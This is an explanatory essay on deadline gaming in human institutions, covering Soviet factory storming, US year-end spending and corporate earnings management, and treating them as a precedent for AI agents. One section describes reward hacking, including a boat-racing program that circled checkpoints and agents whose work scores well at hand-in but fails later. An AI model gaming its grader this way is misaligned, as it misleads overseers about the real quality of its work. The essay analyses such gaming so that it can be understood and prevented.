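# Deadline gaming in human institutions as a precedent for AI agents

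## What deadline gaming is and why a single dated check invites it

Deadline gaming means putting effort into how work will look on the date it is judged, with less concern for what happens to it afterwards. It tends to happen when work is judged only once, on a date known in advance. Economists, education researchers and public administration scholars have long described versions of it among people, and engineers who train AI systems now encounter something similar.

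Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, tried an experiment called performance contracting. Private contractors provided teaching machines and individual lessons for children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' fee depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. The contractors replied that they had agreed to deliver a higher score on that test. That reading of the agreement was arguable, but presumably the schools had wanted the children to learn more than the answers to those questions.

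More precisely, deadline gaming means improving the result of a check made at a known time in ways that leave the lasting value of the work unchanged or lower it. The principal, a term from economics, is the party that sets, checks and rewards the work. The worker is the person or organisation that does it. Durability is how well the work holds up after the check, in use and under later changes. In Texarkana, the contractors were the workers, and durability was what the children still knew and could apply to a new question after the test.

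### Rushing, failing and cheating

A translator games a deadline when she saves time on whatever the client will not have checked by the due date, such as whether a term in chapter two has the same translation in chapter nine. A last-minute rush need not be gaming, since a translator who does nothing for three weeks and then works four nights running may hand in a text as good as a steadier colleague's.

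Poor work from someone who could do no better is not gaming either. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of performance targets in England's National Health Service, Bevan and Hood (2006) give the example of the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where very many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s. The hospital did not try to hide the figures, and Bevan and Hood class it among the "honest triers". One way to tell lack of skill from gaming is to ask whether the work would change if the check came without warning, or a year later. An unskilled worker would produce the same thing.

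Fraud is harder to distinguish from gaming, since a principal who sees only the reported result may be unable to tell which occurred. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met its targets. All may be well. The organisation may have done well where it was measured and badly where it was not. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose ("hitting the target and missing the point"). Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. Only the last is fraud. In gaming, the reported figure is accurate, but people draw the wrong conclusions from it.

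The line between gaming and cheating is not always clear. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Most people would call that cheating, yet her students probably learned no less from it than the Texarkana pupils learned from their contractors. The two cases differ mainly in the rules in force.

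People can game a target without bad intentions. Bevan and Hood's "reactive gamers" broadly share the aims of the people in charge, but game the system when they have reason and opportunity. Bevan and Hood also warn that honest workers can learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage under a target, and begin to behave like the gamers around them. They present this as a risk built into target systems and do not estimate how fast it happens.

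### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Deadline gaming is part of a larger subject, Goodhart's law, which in its familiar form says that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In the early 1970s, economists found that their equations for predicting how much money people would hold had stopped working in most developed countries. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls turning this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, which said that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to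 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, came out of the study of social programmes. It holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in public decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a police force that kept up its rate of solved crimes by recording complaints only after it had solved them.

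Neither law depends on a date. When the British government set a target that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies refused to book appointments further ahead than that, according to a complaint that Bevan and Hood repeat. This tactic worked all year round. Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody misbehaves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), drawing on a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind arises wherever a measure and a goal correlate imperfectly. For example, a basketball team that recruits on height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly, though none of them cheated. In the extremal kind, selecting hard on the measure reaches a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Deadline gaming is narrower. It requires a worker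 who responds to the check, which places it nearest the adversarial kind, and a moment after which the response no longer benefits the worker.

### Four moves

Four ways of gaming a date recur in the human cases.

The most visible form of deadline gaming is bunching effort before the date. Soviet factories did it so regularly that the practice had a name, storming. As with the translator, the rush does harm only if it spoils the output or takes time that should have gone to other work, such as maintenance.

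Borrowing from the next period shifts results, unlike bunching, which shifts effort. A company that brings forward a sale from April to March improves its results for the quarter that is ending but starts the next quarter one sale short.

A worker can narrow the work to what the check measures, dropping or never starting whatever earns no marks. Critics of school testing complain about this narrowing.

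Preparing for the inspector means changing how the work is done just for the check. For example, a site is tidy and fully staffed on the morning of the visit and goes back to normal in the afternoon.

Moving the date without notice would disrupt most of these kinds of gaming. The check would fall between the factory's rushes and on an ordinary day at the site, and the company would have less time to pull sales forward. It would not stop narrowing, which depends on what the check covers and hardly at all on when it happens.

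Repeating the check on a fixed schedule does not solve the problem. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so doing well could lead to a higher target. Managers who expected to keep their posts therefore had a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent and never by 125.

### The multitask model

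Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard account of why workers shift effort away from whatever the principal cannot measure. Earlier theory mostly treated work as a single quantity that a worker supplied more or less of. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model divides work into several parts that compete for the worker's attention.

Suppose the worker chooses efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each task or each aspect of a task. These efforts cost the worker C(t) and bring the principal a benefit B(t). The principal cannot observe effort and has only signals, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the effect of effort on the measurements and ε is random error with covariance matrix Σ. Pay is linear in the signals: w = αᵀx + β, a fixed wage β plus a rate α for each measurement. If r stands for the worker's dislike of risk, the worker chooses t to maximise

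αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

which is expected pay, less the cost of effort, less an allowance for the uncertainty of the income. The principal's benefit B(t) appears nowhere in the expression. It can influence the worker only through the rates α, and a rate can attach only to something that moves a signal.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a teacher with two tasks: basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test does. The best rate of pay for measured basic skills comes out as

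α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. The double subscripts on C describe how marginal costs change. The important one is C₁₂, which is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more valuable the unmeasured task is, the less the school should pay for the measured one. The best rate can even be zero or negative. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the school should pay more for test results than it otherwise would. Much of the disagreement over paying teachers by results is about the sign of C₁₂, which can't be worked out from the algebra alone.

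In another of their examples, a builder divides attention between care, which the homeowner cannot measure, and finishing on time, which anyone can. The example assumes that a punctual job done with no care is worthless, that the builder minds only the total attention the job takes, and that the builder will willingly give a certain amount of it for a fixed wage. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can therefore get a sensible mixture of care and speed by asking for it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on care earns less than an hour spent on speed, so the builder puts all the attention into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

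Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion while home-remodelling contracts seldom do, even though remodelling delays are common and miserable. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause. The all-or-nothing outcome also depends heavily on the assumption that attention is perfectly interchangeable. A real builder working toward a bonus probably takes less care but still takes some.

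Another version of the model is the closest to the problem of durability. The worker divides attention between producing output, which the principal can measure, and looking after equipment, whose change in value is known to be hard to measure. The best contract again pays a fixed wage if the principal owns the equipment. A worker who owns it bears the loss from neglecting it, so the principal can safely offer strong rewards for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales and managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This contrast fits the model, though it can hardly rule out other theories of franchising.

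When work is checked only once, on a set date, its durability is the unmeasured task. On the day of the handover, the roof has not yet leaked. A good inspector will find some signs of a future leak, but a reward based only on that day's inspection cannot depend on whether the roof later leaks.

The model explains bunching less well. In the setting that Holmstrom and Milgrom use to justify linear pay, the worker's effort stays constant throughout the period. Storming requires something more, such as a lump-sum bonus for crossing an output threshold.

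### Ten units of effort

For example, a worker has 10 units of effort to divide between visible quality v and durability d. The principal values the result at √v + √d, so each kind of effort has diminishing returns. The principal gets the most value, 2√5 or about 4.47, when the worker puts 5 units into each.

The worker also cares about durability, perhaps out of pride or because they may still be around when the defects appear, but only a fifth as much as the principal does. The worker therefore maximises √v + 0.2√d. At the maximum, the last unit of effort brings the worker the same gain in either use, so 1/(2√v) = 0.2/(2√d), which gives d = 0.04v. With 10 units in all, v is about 9.6 and d about 0.4. The visible score √v rises 39 per cent, from 2.24 to 3.10, while true value falls 17 per cent, from 4.47 to 3.72.

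| Worker's weight on durability | Visible effort v | Durable effort d | Change in visible score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | +26% | −5% |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | +39% | −17% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | +41% | −29% |

In the bottom rows, a worker who cares a little about durability gets a visible score 39 per cent above the honest worker's, and one who doesn't care about it at all gets 41 per cent above, but the damage rises from 17 to 29 per cent. A principal who sees only the score could barely tell these two workers apart, and would have some reason to promote the one who does more damage.

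The square roots are arbitrary, and fixing effort at 10 units favours the critics of incentives, because people offer rewards partly to get more work done. In this example, if rewarding the visible score raised total effort above about 14.4 units, the principal would be better off despite the lopsided split. Whether a dated check does net harm therefore depends on both how much effort it adds and how badly it misdirects that effort.

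The weight on durability is a rough proxy for the worker's horizon, which is how far off a consequence can be and still affect what a worker or an AI agent does.

### The same problem in a training run

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program repeatedly receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that courses of action that led to high total reward become more likely. The total, or return, is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, after which everything resets. If the episode has a fixed length T, the sum stops at the reward for step T and leaves out anything that would have happened later.

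*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reduces deadline gaming to a toy problem with two states. The program starts in a safe state, where at each step it can either stay and receive nothing or jump to the second state and receive a reward of 1. After the jump, it is stuck there and receives a reward of -1 at every step. The best strategy is to wait until the final step and then jump. A program without access to the remaining time cannot learn to do this, and the best it can do is stay in the safe state.

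The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for how far it travelled. The robot received the remaining time as an input, and it hopped efficiently until the episode was about to end, then threw itself forward in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. They then trained a robot with a method that treated the end of an episode as an interruption and added an estimate of the future reward from its final position. This robot could hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200. The first robot therefore dived because of how its training counted the end of the episode, not because such a robot couldn't hop steadily. If the only goal is distance within the time limit, diving is correct, as it is for a sprinter.

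In this report, an AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task, such as repairing software. Its attempt typically ends when it hands in the work, and a grader then scores the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". The grader may be a set of automated tests, another model or a person. During training, the score serves as the reward. Once the agent is in use, there may be no reward, but the agent keeps the behaviour that training reinforced.

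Reward hacking is getting a high score from a grader by a route its designer did not intend. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likens the general problem to teaching to the test, and retells the story of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but earned its score from checkpoints along the course, so it circled them endlessly and never finished. That example involves no deadline. Deadline gaming by an AI agent is the kind of reward hacking in which the work scores high at hand-in but turns out to be poor later. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats reward hacking in general as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

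Held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while working, are the usual way to find out whether a good score reflects good work. If a program passes the twenty tests its author could read but fails half of another twenty on the same functions, the author has probably fitted the code to the visible tests. A second test with different questions would have exposed the Texarkana contractors. Held-out tests are good at catching work narrowed to fit the visible tests, but like any check run at hand-in, they can detect a later failure only if somebody thought to simulate it.

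### Why give an AI agent a deadline at all

Giving an AI agent's task an end point limits the cost and sets a time when somebody can look at the result and decide what to do next. A homeowner has the same reasons for wanting an end point. With AI agents there is also a safety argument, which concerns the time horizon.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, interprets the discount factor, γ, as the probability that the interaction will continue for another step. With γ at 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the program in effect plans about two seconds ahead. With γ at 0, it is entirely myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. *MONA* (2025) uses myopia as a safeguard. Ordinary training credits early actions with the rewards they lead to, so it can reinforce a long sequence of innocent-looking steps that ends in a hacked reward. If training counts only the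 immediate reward for each action, the hacked reward doesn't reinforce the earlier steps that led to it. To keep some foresight, the method rewards each action according to an overseer's approval of where it is likely to lead, without waiting to see what happens.

A deadline is a milder limit of the same type. If an agent's objective ends with the task, that objective gives it no reason to secure money, access or influence for afterwards, but also no reason to make its work last. A principal can raise the weight on durability from 0.2 towards 1 by making the reward depend on later results. This gives the agent a reason to influence what happens in the meantime, though, and repairing its own defects is only one way to do that. Basing the reward on an overseer's forecast avoids this problem, but durability then depends on how much the overseer can foresee on the day.

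## Storming: rushing to meet a production quota or spend a budget

Soviet planners set output quotas, ministries divided them among factories, and managers' pay and reputations depended on how much of the quota they reported meeting each month. Many factories met it by storming (*shturmovshchina* in Russian), which meant making most of a month's or a quarter's output in a rush at the end. Western economists learned the details largely from emigrants, whom Joseph Berliner interviewed for his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. The Soviet archives have since opened, so historians can check some of what the emigrants said.

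### The Soviet month

Work was slack early in the month. Parts and materials came late, and a worker might lose hours of a shift looking for a missing tool or waiting for somebody to reset a lathe. Filtzer (1996), in *Labor Discipline, the Use of Work Time*, estimates that in the Khrushchev years, the 1950s and early 1960s, the average industrial worker was idle for 13 to 14 per cent of each shift, or more than thirty working days a year. At AZLK, the Moscow factory that made the Moskvich car, the main assembly lines stopped for long stretches almost every day, once for lack of gearboxes and another time for lack of grease.

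The rush then brought overtime and work on days off. Managers kept surplus workers on the payroll all month so that they would have enough for the rush. They were also reluctant to stop machines for maintenance, because they might then miss the plan, so the machines broke down more often. At the Kirov works in Leningrad, workers sometimes discovered faulty hydraulic systems only after final assembly and had to remove them from finished tractors. Filtzer reports that Soviet workers often found a fast, regular pace less tiring than stopping and starting. Factories began the next month with repairs to do, and many still had to finish the previous month's goods.

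Some of the most lopsided figures come from construction. In *Forging Success*, Mark Harrison (2010) studied the files of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. According to one file, builders in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, compared with about 8 per cent a month at an even pace. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. Much the same had happened in the two previous years, and repairs to the new housing of 1959 alone cost 11 million rubles.

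### The bonus at 100 per cent

Managers cared so much about the last few units because their bonuses depended on meeting the plan in full. According to Berliner's figures, which Harrison cites, a factory director who fell one per cent short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. Raising output from 70 to 71 per cent of plan brought no comparable reward.

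A threshold like this does not produce a rush by itself. Suppose a factory has to make 90 tractors in a month, and the strain of making q tractors in ten days is q². Making 30 in each ten-day period produces a total strain of 3 × 900 = 2,700. Making 10, then 20, then 60 produces 100 + 400 + 3,600 = 4,100, about 50% more, so a manager free to choose would work steadily.

The threshold matters once the factory has fallen behind. Suppose it has made only 30 tractors by day 20. A manager paid per tractor, at a rate that makes 30 the best output for any ten days, makes another 30 and ends the month with 60. A manager paid only for reaching 90 rushes to make 60 more if the bonus is worth the strain, and otherwise has no reason to make any more.

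### Why managers stopped at 100

Economists call the Soviet habit of raising the target after a good result the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman analysed it formally in 1980.

Suppose a manager earns b for every unit above target, and planners raise the next month's target by half of any excess. One extra unit earns b now, but if output then returns to its old level, the higher target costs the manager b/2 next month, b/4 the month after, and so on. In general, if planners add a share λ of the excess to the next target, a manager who stays for n more months keeps only b(1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at a half and three months to go, that is an eighth of b, while a manager about to leave keeps all of it. A longer horizon therefore gives the manager more reason to hold back output, although it also gives more reason to look after the machinery.

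Harrison found some evidence of the ratchet in false reports. In 16 cases where managers lied about meeting the plan and the files give the percentage claimed, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9 percent. The managers could have claimed more, and the bonuses for beating the plan were generous. But the sample is small, and managers may also have kept their lies modest because those are harder to detect.

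Shop-floor workers faced a ratchet too. In the 1930s managers helped selected workers set records, which the authorities then used to raise everyone's output norms. According to Filtzer, workers responded by restricting output, or by hiding part of one month's production to claim payment for it later.

### Output that existed only on paper

Managers who could not reach 100 per cent of the plan by storming could still report that they had. Russians called the fictional goods in such reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison draws on summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and on 88 complaints that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the files include a figure, the false portion averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. These falsifications were large and probably not typical, since someone had exposed them and thought them worth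 reporting to Moscow. Emigrants said small falsifications were common and big ones were dangerous, and Harrison infers that far more petty fraud went unrecorded.

False reporting was much more dangerous at some times than at others. During a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, the courts passed four death sentences for it. In normal times, four out of five party cases ended in reassignment to another post or something milder. Superiors often helped conceal the false reports because their own careers depended on the same figures.

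One common method was to report unfinished goods as finished. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk told Moscow it had fulfilled the August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 per cent short of that month's plan, yet on 2 October it reported that the plan was 100.3 per cent fulfilled. Four days later the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble. The factory completed the September plan on 15 October.

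If the workers started September's tanks only after finishing August's, they built 56 per cent of September's quota in the second half of September and 44 per cent in the first half of October. But the factory reported no output for the first two weeks of October, because it had already counted those tanks towards September's quota. Anyone reading its reports would have seen two idle weeks and expected a rush to follow, although the workers were working fairly steadily, but two weeks behind schedule.

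Output records alone cannot distinguish a real rush from unfinished work that managers reported as finished on the last day. Harrison (2009), in an earlier version of *Forging Success*, treats this as a problem for the whole literature on storming, and even asks whether storming ever really existed or whether managers invented it to blame the workforce and cover their own false reports. That doubt probably goes too far, because Filtzer describes forced overtime and surplus workers kept for the busy weeks, which managers would not need if they were only falsifying reports. Still, the share of a month's output recorded in its last ten days may overstate how uneven the work was.

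Falsifying reports could do less damage than actually meeting a target. In 1959 and 1960, officials in the province of Riazan tried to meet an impossible meat target by slaughtering livestock on a huge scale, counting some deliveries twice and including others that had not yet happened. Harrison argues that consumers would eventually have been worse off if the officials had slaughtered more and lied less.

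According to official figures, Soviet industry missed its growth plan in only four of the twenty years from 1960 to 1979. But when the CIA checked nine key industrial products over the same years, it found that output fell short of plan more than 46 per cent of the time. The agency attributed the gap to official statistics overstating growth. Managers' habit of concentrating on whatever was easiest to make, which Filtzer describes, may also have contributed.

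### Bonuses or late supplies?

The bonus explains why a factory that had fallen behind would rush, but not why it had fallen behind. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, looking back at Berliner's book three decades later, traces managers' tactics to both tight output targets and chronic shortages. Filtzer mostly presents storming as a way to make up time lost when supplies failed. On that view, a factory with no bonus might have worked in much the same rhythm, because it could not build tractors without parts.

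The two causes probably reinforced each other. A factory that finished most of its parts in the last days of the month kept its customers waiting until then, and those customers had the same deadline. They hoarded materials to protect themselves, which made the shortages worse.

Daily records of deliveries, stocks and hours worked could help show whether supply or the bonus was the main cause. If it was supply, work should have sped up soon after parts arrived, whatever the date, and factories with full storerooms should have worked evenly. If it was the bonus, work should have slowed on the first of the month even when parts were in stock, and factories that had already met their quota, or had no hope of meeting it, should have slowed before the month ended. The cleanest test would be to move the closing date for some factories without changing their deliveries.

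### The last week of September in Washington

US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary money by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends, or return it to the Treasury. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies did 8.7 per cent of the year's spending in the last week, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

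The deadline falls three hours later on the West Coast than on the East. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every 30 September, at nine in the evening, someone in the East called to ask whether he could use any money in the three hours he had left. Purchase records support his account. On the last day of the year, spending on contracts below $100,000, which get less oversight, was 75 per cent higher in the Pacific time zone. There was no such effect for larger contracts or during the rest of the final week. This pattern is hard to explain except by the later deadline.

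Late funding, the nearest American equivalent of late supplies, seems to matter less. In the 2000s, Congress passed its budgets about ten weeks late on average. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay adds about one percentage point to the share of spending in the final week, so most of the spike would remain even if Congress passed every budget on time. This doesn't establish how much late supplies contributed to Soviet storming, because an American agency with money can usually find something to buy, whereas a Soviet factory often could not.

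Their model also offers a sensible reason for not spending steadily. Early in the year an agency does not know what it will need later, so it keeps a reserve. Divide the year in two, with a budget B. The agency chooses spending x₁ and x₂ to maximise

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], with x₁ + x₂ ≤ B

where v is the value of spending, which rises more slowly as spending grows, and α₁ and α₂ measure how useful money turns out to be in each half. When it chooses x₁, the agency knows α₁ but not α₂. Suppose B is 100, v is the square root, and each α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. In a poor first half the agency spends 20 and keeps 80. In a good one it spends 69 and keeps 31. On average it spends about 45 in the first half and 55 in the second, and it spends the second sum however little there is worth buying, because the money is about to expire.

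### Were the late purchases worse?

Liebman and Mahoney compared ratings of 686 large federal IT projects, worth $130 billion. The ratings combined cost, punctuality and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. Projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on the factors controlled for. Odds ratios can exaggerate a difference. When every project counts equally, 10.6 per cent of last-week projects fell in the bottom two of five rating bands, against 5.7 per cent of the others. Weighted by spending, the figures were 48.7 and 8.6 per cent, so a few very large, poorly rated projects account for much of that gap.

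The difference comes almost entirely from the officers' judgement. Officers who had been at the agency for three years or less, and were less likely to remember the September rush, gave similar results, which suggests that the difference doesn't just reflect prejudice against anything bought in the rush. To test whether bad buyers also procrastinate, Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office. They found a gap of about the same size, though they could identify the office for only 38 per cent of the spending. Competitive contracts were also more likely to attract a single bid at year-end, as one would expect if buyers were in a hurry.

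### Letting the money roll over

Since 1992 the Justice Department has had special permission to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects, where it remains available for up to five years. Its other purchases have no such arrangement. Liebman and Mahoney compared the share of spending that fell in the last week of the year:

| | IT | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% |
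| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department's IT buyers could keep money left over on 30 September for the next fiscal year, so they had to weigh a weak project against better ones they might fund later. Unusually careful management is a less likely explanation, since the department's other spending rose at year-end much as it did elsewhere.

The department showed no fall in quality either, but that evidence is very thin. Only one of its 15 rated IT projects began in the last week of the year, and it happened to be the department's best.

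Rollover works only if Congress leaves the savings alone. If Congress cuts the next budget by the amount an agency saved, the agency does better to spend everything, much as a Soviet manager did better not to exceed the plan. Congress is tempted to take the savings. Senator Tom Coburn, for example, criticised the Justice Department for keeping "unneeded and unspent money" instead of returning it to taxpayers. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, an agency with full rollover could do as much good with 87 cents as it now does with a dollar. Even a one-in-four chance that Congress would leave the savings alone produced more than half of the total gain.

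A short extension helps too. In the simulations, a one-month grace period achieved 41 per cent of the gain from full rollover, and four months achieved 90 per cent. The spike doesn't simply move to the new date in the model, because by then the agency has its new budget as a reserve and can spend the old money gradually. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that softening a deadline can help even if nobody inspects the purchases more closely.

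Extra time would have helped tank factory no. 255 less. Its managers in effect took an illegal two-week grace period, finishing both the August and the September plans on the 15th of the following month. Extra time helps a worker who has had an unlucky month and expects a better one, but a factory whose quota takes up all its capacity cannot catch up in a later month.

Liebman and Mahoney also assume that agencies do not procrastinate. If they do, a hard deadline may force them to act on stalled projects, and a softer one could leave those projects stalled.

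## Earnings management: borrowing from the future to meet a quarterly target

Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish their profits every three months. Before each report, analysts at banks and brokers forecast the company's earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares), and investors treat the average forecast as a target. Managers try to meet that target, to beat the profit from the same quarter a year earlier, and to avoid reporting a loss. Steering reported profit towards these goals is called earnings management. Investors punish a missed forecast mostly by selling the shares, rather than by withholding a bonus as Soviet planners did for a missed quota.

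### Changing the accounts or changing the business

Accountants record income when a company earns it and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when cash changes hands. The differences between profit and cash flow are called accruals, and many of them rest on estimates. For example, a company that sells on credit has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay. Accrual management means choosing those estimates, or the timing of entries in the accounts, to meet a target. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, gives as examples setting aside too little for bad debts and delaying write-offs of assets that have lost their value. Neither directly changes the company's cash flow.

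Real earnings management changes the business itself. A company may cut research, advertising or maintenance, or offer a discount so that customers buy in December instead of January. Roychowdhury defines it as a departure from normal operating practice that managers make to mislead at least some people into thinking the company met its target in the ordinary way. The definition includes motive, so a manager who cancels a research project that no longer looks promising is not managing earnings, though the accounts would look the same.

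Accounting rules leave room for judgement, so both kinds can be legal.

### Two cents short

Suppose a company with 10 million shares is heading for an annual profit two cents a share below the forecast. Ignoring tax, it needs another $200,000.

The company could change an estimate, setting aside $800,000 for bad debts instead of the $1 million it had planned. If the original estimate was right, the other $200,000 of debts go bad next year and take two cents a share off that year's profit. Total profit over the two years is the same.

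It could pull sales forward. The product sells for $100 and costs $50 to make. In December the company offers $10 off to customers who would otherwise have paid full price in January, and sells them 5,000 units at a profit of $40 each. This earns the $200,000, but next year the company loses 5,000 sales that would have earned $50 each, or $250,000. In effect it has borrowed two cents at 25 per cent interest. If it covers next year's shortfall the same way, it will have to repay 3.1 cents the year after. Roychowdhury points out that customers may also learn to wait for the discount.

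It could postpone $200,000 of maintenance. Next year it has to do the work and perhaps spend another $100,000 on a breakdown.

Overproduction is a less obvious method. A manufacturer spreads its factory's fixed costs over all the units it makes, and each unit's share counts against profit only when that unit sells. Say the fixed costs are $1 million and the company sells 40,000 units. If it makes 40,000, each carries $25 of fixed cost. If it makes 50,000, each carries $20, so the charge against this year's profit falls by $200,000. The other $200,000 becomes part of the book value of the 10,000 unsold units and will count against profit next year, along with perhaps $30,000 for storage.

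| Method | This year's profit, cents per share | Next year's | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside less for bad debts | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Overproduce | +2.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Discount to pull sales forward | +2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Postpone maintenance | +2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The amounts are invented, but the accrual method is the only one of the four that wastes no money. Shareholders forced to accept one of them should therefore prefer it, provided the false figure doesn't cause anyone to make a bad decision.

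### What finance chiefs say they would do

Executives prefer the opposite. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviews with another 20. The survey asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if near the end of a quarter it seemed likely to miss its target.

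| Action | Kind | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | Real | 80% |
| Delay a new project, at a small sacrifice in value | Real | 55% |
| Book revenue this quarter if either quarter is justifiable | Accrual | 40% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | Real | 39% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accrual | 28% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accrual | 21% |
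| Alter accounting assumptions | Accrual | 8% |

One finance chief explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge an ordinary business decision. The timing of the survey probably mattered too. Graham and colleagues collected some of the answers in November 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting an estimate.

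Another question described a worthwhile project, returning 16 per cent against a 12 per cent cost of capital, that would take ten cents off this quarter's earnings per share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent if the company would still meet the forecast, 59 per cent if the project would turn an exact hit into a ten-cent miss, and 52 per cent if the company was already 50 cents short. A Soviet manager who had no hope of reaching 100 per cent had little reason to rush. Few executives applied the same logic and treated a certain miss as freedom to invest. They apparently expected each further cent of shortfall to hurt, as it would if investors also judge the size of a miss.

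The survey's best-known result is that 78 per cent of respondents would give up some value to avoid a bumpy path of earnings. Of all respondents, 52 per cent would make a small sacrifice, 24 per cent a moderate one and 2 per cent a large one. The question was about smooth earnings over time, which is related to hitting a target but not the same. Only about one executive in ten responded, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, people rarely invent admissions of this sort, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, they argue that companies lose more value chasing targets than investors lost in the famous frauds. That comparison must be rough, since the survey asked executives to describe the size of the sacrifice in words, not dollars.

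Bonuses seemed to matter less than in the Soviet case. While 86 per cent of executives agreed that meeting benchmarks builds credibility with the market, and 77 per cent that it helps management's reputation, only 40 per cent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. Companies often set their internal bonus targets above the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast may not earn anyone a bonus. Job security seemed to matter more, with one executive saying, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

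Several chief financial officers said they avoided beating forecasts by a wide margin because analysts would then expect more. They preferred to save the extra earnings for a weaker quarter.

### Too many small profits

Researchers can also look for earnings management in the earnings companies report. If companies weren't managing earnings to avoid losses, small profits should be about as common as small losses. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's earnings and unusually many small increases. They estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit instead.

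A pile-up of results just past a threshold is called bunching. It is useful for detecting gaming even when we don't know how the gaming was done, but it may have another cause.

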